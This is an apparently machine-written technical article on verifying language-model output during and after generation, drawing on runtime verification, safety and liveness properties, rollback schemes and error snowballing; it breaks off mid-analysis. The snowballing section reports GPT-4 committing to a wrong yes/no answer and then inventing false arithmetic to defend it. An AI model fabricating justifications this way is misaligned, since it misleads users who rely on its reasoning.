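# Checking a language model's output during generation and after it

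## Checking while a model writes and checking what it has written

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People use these models to write reports and computer code, do calculations and answer factual questions, but some of the output is wrong. The usual remedy is to have a person, a second model or an ordinary program check for mistakes. They can check the complete text, or check the partial text while the model is still writing. Two older fields of engineering, runtime verification and fault tolerance, deal with similar choices. Runtime verification is the theory of judging a running program from its behaviour so far, and fault tolerance is the design of systems that keep working when some of their parts fail.

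### How a mistake becomes input

Engineers call the small pieces tokens; a token is a word or a fragment of one. To produce the next token, the model takes in the user's request together with every token it has already written, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiers in the Loop*, who use models to translate programs from one computer language into another, write this step as

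$$p_M(y_i \mid y_{<i}, S)$$

This is the probability that the model $M$ assigns to the token $y_i$, given the source text $S$ and the prefix $y_{<i}$, which is all the output before $y_i$.

The formula does not distinguish a true prefix from a false one. The model uses a wrong number in the next computation just as it would a right one, and because it has learned to continue texts coherently, it tends to write something that agrees with that number. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that models of this kind have "no mechanism to correct their own errors". That was a fair description in 2021, but newer models often correct an earlier step. They do so by writing more text, so the wrong tokens stay in the prefix unless other software deletes them.

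Suppose a company's accounts show revenue of €12 million and costs of €9 million, and a model writes a five-sentence report. It writes, in order, that revenue was €12 million, that costs were €7 million, that the company employs 85 people, that profit was €5 million, and that a second factory will open next year. The arithmetic behind the fourth sentence is correct, since 12 minus 7 is 5. The profit figure is wrong only because the second sentence misstates the costs.

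An interleaved check runs on part of an output before the model has written the rest. Here, a checker with access to the accounts might read each sentence as the model completes it. It passes the first sentence and flags the second, which the software deletes and has the model write again, ideally with the right figure. When the model reaches the fourth sentence, the prefix contains costs of €9 million, so the model is likely to write a profit of €3 million.

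A post hoc check runs on the finished output, after all five sentences are written, so it finds two false figures where the interleaved check found one. An editor has to correct both, because correcting only the costs leaves a report with revenue of 12, costs of 9 and a profit of 5, which no longer add up.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a general argument for checking early. It holds that an early deviation raises the risk of further error at every later position unless an inspection interrupts this effect. The proof assumes an inspector that fully corrects every deviation it finds and never makes the text worse, a standard few real checkers could meet.

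### Four choices that look like one

Timing alone may not explain the better result in the first version of the story, because the two versions also differ in what followed the failed check: deletion and rewriting in one, an edit by hand in the other. The designer of a checking system has to decide when the check runs, what unit of text it examines, who or what does the checking, and what happens after a failure.

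The unit being checked can be a token, a sentence, a step in a calculation or the whole text. Its size limits how early checking can start but doesn't determine when checking happens. A checker that needs the whole text cannot start early. Zhou and colleagues point out that a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, can give a meaningful verdict only on a structurally complete piece of code. Their system therefore pauses at the end of a statement, a block, a function or the full program. If it pauses only at the end of the program, it is an ordinary post hoc check. Cobbe and colleagues used their trained checker only to rank complete solutions, even though it gives a score after every token.

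In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) extract equations from a model's mathematical reasoning and pass them to a computer algebra program, which evaluates both sides numerically in about 22 to 25 milliseconds. In *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) train a second language model to judge the newest sentence in light of the ones before it. Either checker could work equally well on a finished text. The algebra program is quick and does not depend on the writing model's assessment of its own work, but it checks each equation in isolation, so it would accept 12 − 7 = 5 in the company report.

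The fourth choice, what to do when a check fails, has the widest range of options. The software may only log the failure, in which case flagging an error early in the second sentence does nothing to correct the fourth. It may also reject the output, repair part of it, or restart from the beginning. Zhou and colleagues save a checkpoint, a state to which generation can return, each time the checks pass. After a failure they perform a rollback, in which the software discards text back to a checkpoint and the model tries again, given the compiler's error message. If the same error returns, the software rolls back further, from the statement to the enclosing block or function, since the cause may be earlier in the code. In a milder approach, Elimelech and colleagues keep the faulty equation, delete only what the model wrote after it, and add a note that the line is wrong, along with the two values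 that don't match. The model has to find the repair. A monitor is a checker that follows the output as the model produces it, together with a rule for what to do when a check fails.

Published comparisons often change other things along with the timing of the check. Ko and colleagues compared sentence-by-sentence checking and repair with a version that waits for the full answer and regenerates all of it if the check fails. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, answering ambiguous questions from memory, both versions raised a combined score for text quality and factual correctness from 26.4 to 32.3. Repairs took 68.6 new tokens per answer in the sentence-by-sentence version and 113.6 in the other. However, the versions also differed in how much text they regenerated, and a system that checked the full answer but rewrote only the faulty sentences might have saved tokens too.

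Elimelech and colleagues come closer to holding the checker fixed. They ran their detection rule during generation in one condition and replayed it on finished, undisturbed answers in the other. The share of answers it flagged differed by no more than about two percentage points. Among flagged answers, accuracy was 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points higher when the flag had interrupted the model. But they did not repair the flagged answers in the replay, so this difference compares intervention with no intervention. It does not show how well repairing finished answers with the same program would have worked. *interwhen* (2026) includes a more relevant comparison, which uses the same verifiers and number of attempts for checking during and after generation.

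### Designs that check the finished text

The simplest way to use a post hoc check is best-of-n, in which the model generates n complete outputs and a checker chooses one. Cobbe and colleagues gave an early demonstration on grade-school mathematics problems. They had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the checker, on those labels to estimate the chance that a solution is correct. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. This improved performance about as much as they would have expected from making the model thirty times larger. Performance began to fall beyond 400 solutions, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the checker scores highly.

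No text gets repaired in this scheme. A report with the wrong costs simply loses to another report, provided that another has the costs right and that the checker prefers it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, turns these two conditions into an exact formula for a checker that accepts or rejects each candidate, after which the system submits one of the accepted candidates at random. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is correct, $\tau$ the chance that the checker accepts a correct one, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then the chance of accepting any given candidate is $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$, and the chance of submitting a correct answer after $N$ attempts is

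$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the probability of success approaches $\tau p/s$, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If $p = 0.3$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of including a correct one, but the system submits a correct one only about 66% of the time, and further attempts hardly help. The same gap appears in real data. When Iyengar compared many solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to competition problems, at least one was correct for 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote stayed near 43%.

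Other designs check the individual claims in a text, meaning the statements that can be true or false on their own. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that researches a finished passage and then revises it. A language model first writes questions that cover the passage, such as what the company's costs were, and a web search finds evidence for each one. The system then prompts the model to judge whether the passage and the evidence imply the same answer, and prompts it again for a minimal edit only if they disagree. The software rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half the original text. Gao and colleagues limited the edits because a reviser could score perfectly on support by replacing the passage with a copy of some document. For the same reason, they measured both how much of the revised text the evidence supports and how much of the original survives.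 They avoided calling the method fact-checking because the source may itself be wrong.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures a text's accuracy but doesn't correct its errors. It splits the text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the share that a chosen source supports. It checks facts instead of whole sentences because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did. The ChatGPT of that time scored 58% on biographies checked against Wikipedia. The score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by writing less. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE; Wei and colleagues, 2024) also splits a text into facts but looks each one up with a search engine. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the accompanying score, F1@K, also counts recall, which here means the number of supported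 facts in an answer relative to the length people prefer.

Chain-of-Verification, by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), needs no outside source. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers them separately from the draft, and uses the results to write a revised answer. If the model could see a figure such as "€7 million" in its draft while answering, it would be likely to repeat it. An early alternative, the method in *Ever* (2023), validates and corrects each sentence before the model writes the next.

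*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, November 2026) surveys 116 works on reducing false statements without retraining the model. Five of them revise claims, all from 2024 or earlier. Forty-eight alter the model's internal computations, and 29 of those are from 2026. Huang cautions that the counts reflect the survey's selection, which leans towards the second group, so they are weak evidence that claim revision has gone out of use. The survey lists FActScore and the question set that SAFE was made for as benchmarks for scoring other methods.

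Huang's criterion for a revision is more useful than the counts. It holds that a revision's value depends on what information the second pass has that the first lacked. RARR adds web pages. Chain-of-Verification adds only a fresh attempt by the same model, which may have learned the same error. Editing can go wrong even with good evidence. Huang compares RARR with EFEC, an older trained editor that received the same drafts and evidence. On answers to factual questions, EFEC raised the measure of support by 12.9 points but preserved the original intent in 16% of cases, while RARR raised support by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90%.

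### Where an output ends

Whether a check is interleaved or post hoc depends on where someone draws the boundary of a finished output. In current systems that boundary could be drawn in several places, though it seems obvious for a five-sentence report.

Many models now write a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the developer pays for but cannot see. A check on the reasoning just before the answer begins is interleaved if the output is everything the model generates for the request, and post hoc if the output is the reasoning alone. Such a check can catch a mistake before it reaches the answer, but a developer who sees only the answer cannot run it.

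The visible text does not always come last, either. The models that OpenAI describes there, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, can show some text, think further, and then show more. Labels mark the text as "commentary" or "final_answer", and OpenAI warns that if a developer's software drops the labels, a preamble may be mistaken for the final answer. A post hoc checker would then approve or reject the preamble before the model had written its answer.

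In a chain of agents, where one model's output becomes another's input, the same check can be both post hoc and interleaved. Suppose one model writes the company report and a second uses it to write a letter to shareholders. A check between the two steps is post hoc for the report, which is already written, and interleaved for the chain, which still has to produce the letter. If the check catches the wrong cost figure, the letter can still be correct, even though the report contains a wrong profit.

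In the third case, a model rechecks its own work without being asked. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, used language models to label the steps in 1,260 reasoning traces from five models. Reasoning models checked a step midway 19.1 times per trace on average, and went back over a complete first answer 6.1 times. The midway checks were of some use, since when a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the correction was more likely to be right than the original. But Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found that 85 to 95% of rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

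If the output is the whole trace, all these rechecks are interleaved, even those that review a complete first answer. They still aren't monitors, because no rule outside the model determines when a recheck happens or what must follow if it fails. The model is also checking its own writing, so Huang's criterion fully applies. A model that never had the accounts can reread its report and correctly confirm that 12 minus 7 is 5, but it can't check whether the 12 and the 7 match the accounts.

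## Which requirements can be judged from an unfinished text

A checker with access to the accounts still can't judge everything about the company report while the model is writing it. Once the second sentence is complete, the checker can tell that the cost figure is wrong, but it can't yet tell whether the report omits the company's debts, because a later sentence may mention them. Runtime verification has precise terms for this difference. Computer scientists developed them for running programs, and they fit written text after one adjustment.

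### Three verdicts on a running program

In runtime verification, a run of a program is a sequence of events, such as a login, a payment or an error message. A property is a set of acceptable sequences, and a run satisfies the property if it is in that set. A monitor has to judge the run from a prefix, the events so far. Much of the theory concerns programs that may run forever, so the monitor may never have a complete run to judge.

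Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, sorts prefixes by what can still follow them. Let $P$ be the property, $u$ a prefix and $w$ an infinite continuation. Then

$$u \text{ is bad if } uw \notin P \text{ for every } w, \qquad u \text{ is good if } uw \in P \text{ for every } w$$

The monitor outputs "violated" after a bad prefix, "satisfied" after a good one and "not yet known" after any other. Bollig credits Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart with elaborating this three-valued scheme. A verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" never changes, because it holds for every possible continuation.

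Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider published the standard definition of liveness in 1985, along with a formal definition of safety. Every violation of a safety property shows up in some bad prefix, which is a beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. An example of a safety property is "The program never makes a payment before a login." Schneider later showed that safety properties are the only ones a monitor can enforce purely by halting the program. A liveness property, such as "The program eventually sends a receipt," has no bad prefixes, so any beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

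A monitor can confirm that a receipt has been sent, but it can never establish that none will be sent. The receipt rule is therefore also a co-safety property, meaning that every run that satisfies it has a good prefix.

Pnueli and Zaks introduced the related notion of monitorability. A property is monitorable if every prefix has some finite extension that is good or bad, so that a verdict always remains possible. A prefix with no such extension is called ugly. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable. "The program answers infinitely many requests" is not, because any prefix can be continued in a way that satisfies the property or in a way that violates it.

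A monitor may never detect a violation of a monitorable property. The receipt rule is monitorable, but a run without a receipt would leave the monitor at "not yet known" forever. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) therefore treats detecting satisfaction and detecting violations separately. For violations, which matter for catching errors, it calls a property bad monitorable if it has at least one bad prefix or if no run can violate it. The receipt rule meets neither condition.

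### When the run is a text

A model's output ends, either because the model produces an end marker or because the software reaches a length limit. Let $A$ be the set of acceptable finished texts. A prefix is bad if no finite continuation turns it into a member of $A$. Nothing can follow the end marker, so every finished text outside $A$ has a bad prefix, even if that prefix is the complete text. Formally, this makes every requirement on a single text a safety property.

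The table shows the earliest point at which a violation of each of several requirements becomes certain. It assumes that the checker is perfect and has all the information it needs, and that the model cannot delete what it has written.

| Requirement | A violation is certain | Satisfaction is certain |
|---|---|---|
| No invented citation | when the citation is complete | at the end |
| Valid arithmetic | when the equation is complete | at the end |
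| No contradiction between parts | when the second of two clashing statements is complete | at the end |
| At least one source given | at the end | when the first source is complete |
| Nothing important omitted | at the end | when the last important item appears |
| Every figure has a source somewhere | at the end | at the end |
| The question answered | at the end | when an answer appears, if later text cannot withdraw it |
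| Equal treatment of two users | never from one text | never from one text |

Even in the easy cases, the checker may have to wait for a little more text before it can report a violation. After "12 − 7 = 6", the model could still write "− 1", which would make the equation true, so the violation is certain only when the next token shows that the equation has ended. Similarly, a partly written citation title may match no real paper until the model adds two more words.

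Contradictions can take much longer to detect. If the company report gives costs of €7 million in its second sentence and €9 million in its last, a checker without the accounts cannot flag either figure until the last sentence. It then has evidence that one figure is wrong, but cannot tell which. In this example the earlier figure is false, so the detection lag covers nearly the whole text.

To judge omissions, a checker needs a list of what the text should contain. It can tick items off as they appear, but it usually cannot count the rest as omissions until the text is finished, because they may still appear. A length limit can allow an earlier decision. For example, if a report may have at most 200 words and still lacks a source after 199, a violation is certain if citing a source takes more than one word.

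The rule that every figure needs a source somewhere in the text is the hardest to judge early. A later source can fix a violation and a later figure can create one, so neither verdict is certain before the end. For a program that runs forever, the equivalent rule isn't monitorable, because no finite part of the run can settle whether the program follows it. If the rule sets a deadline, such as requiring the source in the same sentence as the figure, a violation is certain when that sentence ends. But this stricter rule also rejects some good reports, such as those that list their sources at the end.

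Several recent systems apply these ideas to language models. *PrefixGuard* (2026) checks the actions of agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) against six handwritten safety properties. For each property, it uses a state machine with two to four states, one of which is "bad". The machine enters that state exactly when the prefix is bad and never leaves it. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, which translates the messages of a conversation into simple true-or-false statements and then checks rules about what must have happened earlier.

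The rules in *interwhen* also take the values true, false and unknown. For example, one rule says that the refund for a cancelled order may go only to the original payment source. Its value is unknown until the partial output contains both that source and the proposed destination. "True" is weaker than "satisfied" in Bollig's scheme, because a correct refund now does not rule out a wrong one later. The system therefore counts an output as compliant only if no rule is false at any step.

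### Requirements that compare several texts

Some requirements can't be judged from a single text, even a finished one. Suppose two customers with identical finances ask a bank's model whether they qualify for a loan, and the model answers yes to one and no to the other. Either answer might be defensible on its own, so the unequal treatment is visible only when the two are compared. Clarkson and Schneider named requirements of this kind hyperproperties. A hyperproperty divides sets of runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, whereas a property does this for single runs.

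A monitor for a hyperproperty has to store the runs it has seen and keep checking the growing collection, as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) points out. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) distinguishes two ways the runs can reach the monitor. In the sequential model, they arrive one after another. The bank's monitor would then detect the unequal treatment only while the language model was answering the second customer, when the first might already have acted on the reply. In the parallel model, a fixed number of runs arrive together, one position at a time. The bank could have the language model answer each request alongside a copy with a different name, and stop both answers as soon as they diverge on the decision.

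Two conflicting answers are enough to show a violation, but no finite number of matching pairs can show that the model treats all customers equally. With a language model, the same customer might also get different answers on two tries because the software picks tokens at random, so a bank would probably want to compare approval rates over many requests. *SoK* notes that plain temporal logic cannot do arithmetic, so a limit on a rate over a moving window of events has to be written in a richer language.

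### False statements made on purpose

A checker that looks up every figure in the company's accounts would flag the false sentence "Costs were €7 million" in the company report. It would also flag "If costs had been €7 million, profit would have been €5 million", even though that sentence is true and might be worth telling shareholders.

Mathematical proofs contain much longer stretches of this kind. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, print a 16-step proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Step 1 supposes the opposite, that only finitely many exist, and step 3 lists them all as $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Step 5 multiplies them together and adds one:

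$$N = p_1 \cdots p_n + 1$$

Every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so some prime $q$ divides $N$. This $q$ can't be one of the listed primes, because a prime that divides both $N$ and the product would also divide their difference, which is 1. But the list was supposed to contain every prime. Step 15 is this contradiction, and step 16 drops the supposition and gives the conclusion that there are infinitely many primes.

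A monitor that deletes false statements would delete step 1 every time the model wrote it, so a correct proof would never get past its first line. Waiting for a few more sentences would not help, since the false supposition stays in force for 15 of the 16 steps.

In the system that produced this example, language models judge whether each step's justification supports it. The supposition stays on record as a supposition until the last step replaces the entire record with the conclusion. The only step a judge initially rejected was step 2, which shortened the label "Assumption H (for contradiction)" to "Assumption H", and a filter overruled that objection because it concerned only notation. One famous proof is weak evidence that such judges handle suppositions reliably, but it shows what they have to keep track of.

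Formal proof systems track exactly which statements a proof may rely on at each line. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) keeps these statements in an assumption base. A hypothesis enters the base when the proof introduces it and leaves when its scope closes, and the system rejects any step that relies on a statement outside the base. In the prover of *Generative Logic* (2025), a subproof can use everything established outside it, but the rest of the proof cannot use what holds only inside. When the subproof reaches its goal, the prover passes the result outward without the assumption and removes everything else.

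Using a supposition after its scope has closed is an error as soon as it happens, but failing to close one is certain to be an error only when the text ends. A checker can also mistake a supposition for an established fact. *ProofCompass* (2025) guards against this by instructing its checking model that if a proof temporarily assumes "not A", a lemma that states "not A" as a fact is incorrect.

Ordinary prose has no such brackets, so a model may open a supposition with "suppose" or "let's try" and abandon it with nothing clearer than "hmm". In 1,260 labelled reasoning traces, Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 in which the model worked through alternatives one at a time. Guesses that the model is about to test are therefore more common than assumptions it means to refute. To solve $x^2 + x = 30$, for example, a model might try $x = 4$, get 20, and move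 on to $x = 5$. The first guess is false but harmless, and the model can use the result to choose a higher number.

One remedy is to have the model mark its suppositions. The prompt in *VeryTrace* (2026) tells it to state the premises and assumptions it uses at every step. In *interwhen*, a separate copy of the model reads the text so far and extracts the values to be checked, such as the moves made in a maze, so the original model doesn't have to change how it reasons. With either method, a monitor should check whether claims made under a supposition follow from it, and should check the truth only of claims the text asserts outside it.

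### Valid steps and completable prefixes

A proof checker of this sort judges whether a step is valid, meaning that it follows from the statements in force. A step can be valid even if the prefix can no longer become a correct text, and invalid even if the prefix still can.

Suppose a customer has paid €11,000, and a model has to work out which of three invoices, for €3,000, €5,000 and €6,000, the payment covers. It takes them in order, writes "include" or "leave out" for each, and keeps a running total, but cannot change earlier decisions. The correct answer is to leave out the first and include the other two. If the model includes the first, its running total of €3,000 is correct and below €11,000, so a step checker passes the step. But the final total can now only be €3,000, €8,000, €9,000 or €14,000. The prefix is bad because no continuation reaches €11,000. This is one of several ways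 in which valid steps can lead to a wrong result.

The reverse happens when a model writes "12 − 7 = 6. Wait, that should be 5." If every equation in the text must be right, this became a bad prefix as soon as the invalid equation was complete, but if only the final figure must be right, it was never a bad prefix.

In practice, a prefix that contains a wrong step can often still be completed correctly. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to continue from a wrong first step as though it were their own. Accuracy fell by between 3.7% and 11.4% for most of them and did not fall for one, although recovery took extra tokens. Lee and colleagues found that only 14.4% of erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces contributed to a wrong final answer.

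Researchers who train step checkers have to decide whether they require every step to be correct or only the final answer. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) scores each step by the probability that it is correct given that all earlier steps are, and multiplies the scores. A step with a score of zero makes the product zero for every continuation, even if the model later corrects the error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) likewise labels every prefix after an error as erroneous. Both methods suit a requirement that the text contain no wrong step, but they are too strict if only the answer matters. The labelling rules in *Beyond the First Error* (2025) count a later step as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach. To avoid crediting a wrong step for a later recovery, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a model label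 the step as incorrect even when later reasoning repairs it and reaches the right answer.

Taken literally, completability is a very lenient standard for free text, because almost any prefix can continue with "Everything above is wrong, and the correct answer is as follows." A useful monitor therefore has to estimate how likely a good ending is, or work with a requirement that doesn't allow retractions. *PrefixGuard* does some of both, since it raises an alert on a bad prefix and estimates the probability that a run will reach such a prefix.

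### What a prefix checker saves

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, study an ideal checker $V$ that decides whether a prefix $s$ is completable:

$$V(s) = 1 \text{ exactly when some continuation } s' \text{ gives } ss' \in A$$

So $V(s) = 0$ exactly when $s$ is a bad prefix. They measure computation by counting calls to the generator, each of which produces one token.

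In the paper's simplest example, the output has $D$ tokens, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. If the system checks only complete strings and starts over after each failure, each attempt takes $D$ calls and succeeds with probability $1/2^D$, so it needs $D \cdot 2^D$ calls on average. If it checks each token as it is generated and redraws only that token until it is correct, it needs an average of two calls per token, or $2D$ in total. For ten tokens, the first method averages 10,240 calls and the second averages 20.

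This comparison changes the response to a failed check as well as its timing. A third procedure separates the two. Let the system generate the whole string, use $V$ to find the first wrong token, keep everything before it and regenerate the rest. On average the generator produces one wrong token at each position before it gets that position right, and a wrong token at position $i$ also wastes the $D - i$ tokens after it. The expected cost is

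$$D + \frac{D(D+1)}{2}$$

which is 65 calls for ten tokens. Keeping the good part of the text accounts for the fall from 10,240 to 65, and checking earlier for the fall from 65 to 20. For 100 tokens, the two procedures that keep good text need 5,150 and 200 calls, while starting afresh needs more than $10^{32}$. In this example, then, the exponential saving comes from locating the error and rolling back to it, which a post hoc check can also do.

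Botta and colleagues also prove that without a checker, some tasks require exponentially many calls to the generator, whatever procedure is used. In their construction, the output must contain an even number of ones, but the generator makes the number odd at the last position unless the first $D-1$ digits match a hidden string. Querying the generator with fewer than $D-1$ digits reveals nothing about that string, so a procedure has to search through $2^{D-1}$ candidates. The paper gives this as the minimum expected number of calls. Trying the candidates in random order would take about half as many on average, but the growth is still exponential. The ideal checker $V$ would not help here, because it tests only whether an acceptable continuation exists. Any unfinished string of digits can still end up with an even number of ones, but this generator almost never writes such a continuation.

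The invoice problem shows another limit. It is a form of the knapsack problem, which the same paper uses to prove that producing an acceptable output can be NP-hard (no fast general method is known) even when checking a finished output is easy. With 40 invoices, a perfect prefix checker could guide the model to a solution in at most 80 queries, by testing "include" and "leave out" for each invoice in turn. But to answer the first query, the checker must determine whether any selection from the other 39 invoices makes up the required sum, which is nearly the whole original problem. The count of generator calls excludes this work, so prefix checking saves computation overall only where bad prefixes are easy to recognise, as with a closing bracket that matches no opening one.

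Checking each token can also change how likely the system is to produce each acceptable text. Suppose the output is three random binary digits and must contain at least one zero. Generating complete strings and rejecting 111 gives each of the seven acceptable strings the same probability. A prefix checker allows 11, because a zero can still follow, and then forces the last digit to be zero. The string 110 then has probability 1/4, and each of the other six has probability 1/8. The difference hardly matters to someone who needs one correct proof, but it could matter in a survey or a simulation.

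Real prefix checkers have to learn to recognize bad prefixes, and they make mistakes. Botta and colleagues trained a small checker for a model that completes strings of nested brackets. On 10,000 unusual prompts, allowing up to four rollbacks of four tokens each cut the average number of errors from 462 to 200. When the software already excluded the least likely tokens, errors fell less, from 240 to 179. They then had CodeLlama, an open model for programming, write test cases for a simple function. The share of requested cases that were correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. With a checker that returned random scores, it was 66.3%, so rollback made very little difference without a competent checker.

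## How one mistake leads to more in the same text

In the example with strings of zeros, a wrong token had no effect on whether the model got the next one right. Early checking saved computation there, but it didn't make the model more accurate. In the company report, however, correcting the costs in time would also have prevented the wrong profit. How much this strengthens the case for early checking depends on how often one error causes another, which seems to vary a lot between kinds of text.

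### Independent and linked errors

The simplest model of a long output treats it as $n$ steps, each right with probability $p$ regardless of what came before, so the chance that every step is right is $p^n$. If $p$ is 0.99, a language model gets through 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and through 500 steps less than 1% of the time. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this kind of calculation to argue that language models are doomed to fail at long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, so the chance of success should fall more slowly as a text grows.

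Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% chance of success, the formula gives 69 steps when $p$ is 0.99 and 693 when $p$ is 0.999. It assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

If errors were independent, checking during generation would find them sooner but would not prevent any. A text of 100 steps, each correct with probability $p = 0.99$, would contain one error on average, whether the checker looks at each step or only at the finished text.

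Now suppose that errors are linked. Let $a$ be the chance that a claim is false when the claim before it is true, and $b$ the chance that it is false when the claim before it is false. Over a long text, the share $e$ of false claims settles at the value where

$$e = a(1-e) + be, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{a}{1-(b-a)}$$

If a perfect checker replaced each false claim before the model continued, every claim would follow a true one, and the share of false claims would be only $a$. The proportion of errors avoided is therefore

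$$\frac{e-a}{e} = b-a$$

When $a$ is 1% and $b$ is 20%, a claim is twenty times as likely to be false if it follows an error, yet repairing each error immediately prevents only 19% of errors. The rest would have arisen anyway. The benefit of immediate repair depends on the difference between the two rates, so a large ratio can be misleading. This calculation is crude because it assumes that only the preceding claim has an effect. In the company report, a sentence about staff comes between the costs and the profit, but an error in the costs could still affect the profit.

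The chance of a text with no errors doesn't depend on $b$, which applies only after a first error. This matters for interpreting failures on long tasks. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3 30B, an open model, completed 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would be expected to complete 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. The paper suggests that agents persist in their errors. But if a single uncorrected error is enough to fail a task, further errors cannot lower the success rate.

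Longer tasks may have harder steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths and compared accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy on these steps was lower in the longer version in all four experiments. Later errors cannot have caused this drop, so something else about the longer task must have. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt.

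### Defending a wrong answer

The term "snowballing" for linked errors comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it snowballs when the model makes further false statements to stay consistent with it.

One study used three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the answer was always yes. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Those in the third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another. The answer was always no in the second and third sets.

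When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT yes-or-no questions, the models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning, and then justified that answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When shown its own false justifications in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain most of these errors, which the models made after committing to an answer.

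Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to give the opposite answer would fail nearly all of them. GPT-4's overall accuracy of 17% therefore doesn't show how often models snowball in ordinary use. Asking the models to think step by step removed all errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a snowballed claim. Many newer models reason before they answer, which keeps them from committing to a "yes" or "no" too early, but a mistake in the reasoning can also lead to further mistakes.

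### False claims in long factual answers

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied long factual answers by eleven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. For most of the analyses, Anthropic's model Claude split each answer into claims and searched the web for support.

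Two measures describe how accuracy changes within an answer. The initial gap is the share of unsupported claims at the start, and degradation is the relative rise in that share by the end:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}}{h_{\text{start}}}$$

On open-domain questions, 63.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer. That share grew by 13.9% in relative terms, which implies about 72% by the end. The largest model's share started at 11.1% and grew by 152.8%, which implies about 28%. The paper's title is thus true only of the relative rise, and the larger model was still far more accurate at the end.

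Chakrabarti then compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one. The comparison in the table uses only answers that contained both kinds, to exclude topics on which a model gets everything right or everything wrong.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
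| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The claim that bigger models snowball faster is based on the ratio, or relative risk, which rises with model size. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, however, the difference hardly changes, and the ratio keeps growing because spontaneous errors become rarer. By the formula above, repairing errors immediately would avoid about a fifth of the unsupported claims in each of the three larger models.

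The first false claim may not cause the extra risk of another. Neighbouring claims often concern the same detail, so they may be false because the model has little information about it. Leaving out the answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong only partly solves this problem.

To test for causation, Chakrabarti ran a larger model from the same family alongside the one writing the answer. For each candidate token $x$, their disagreement is

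$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

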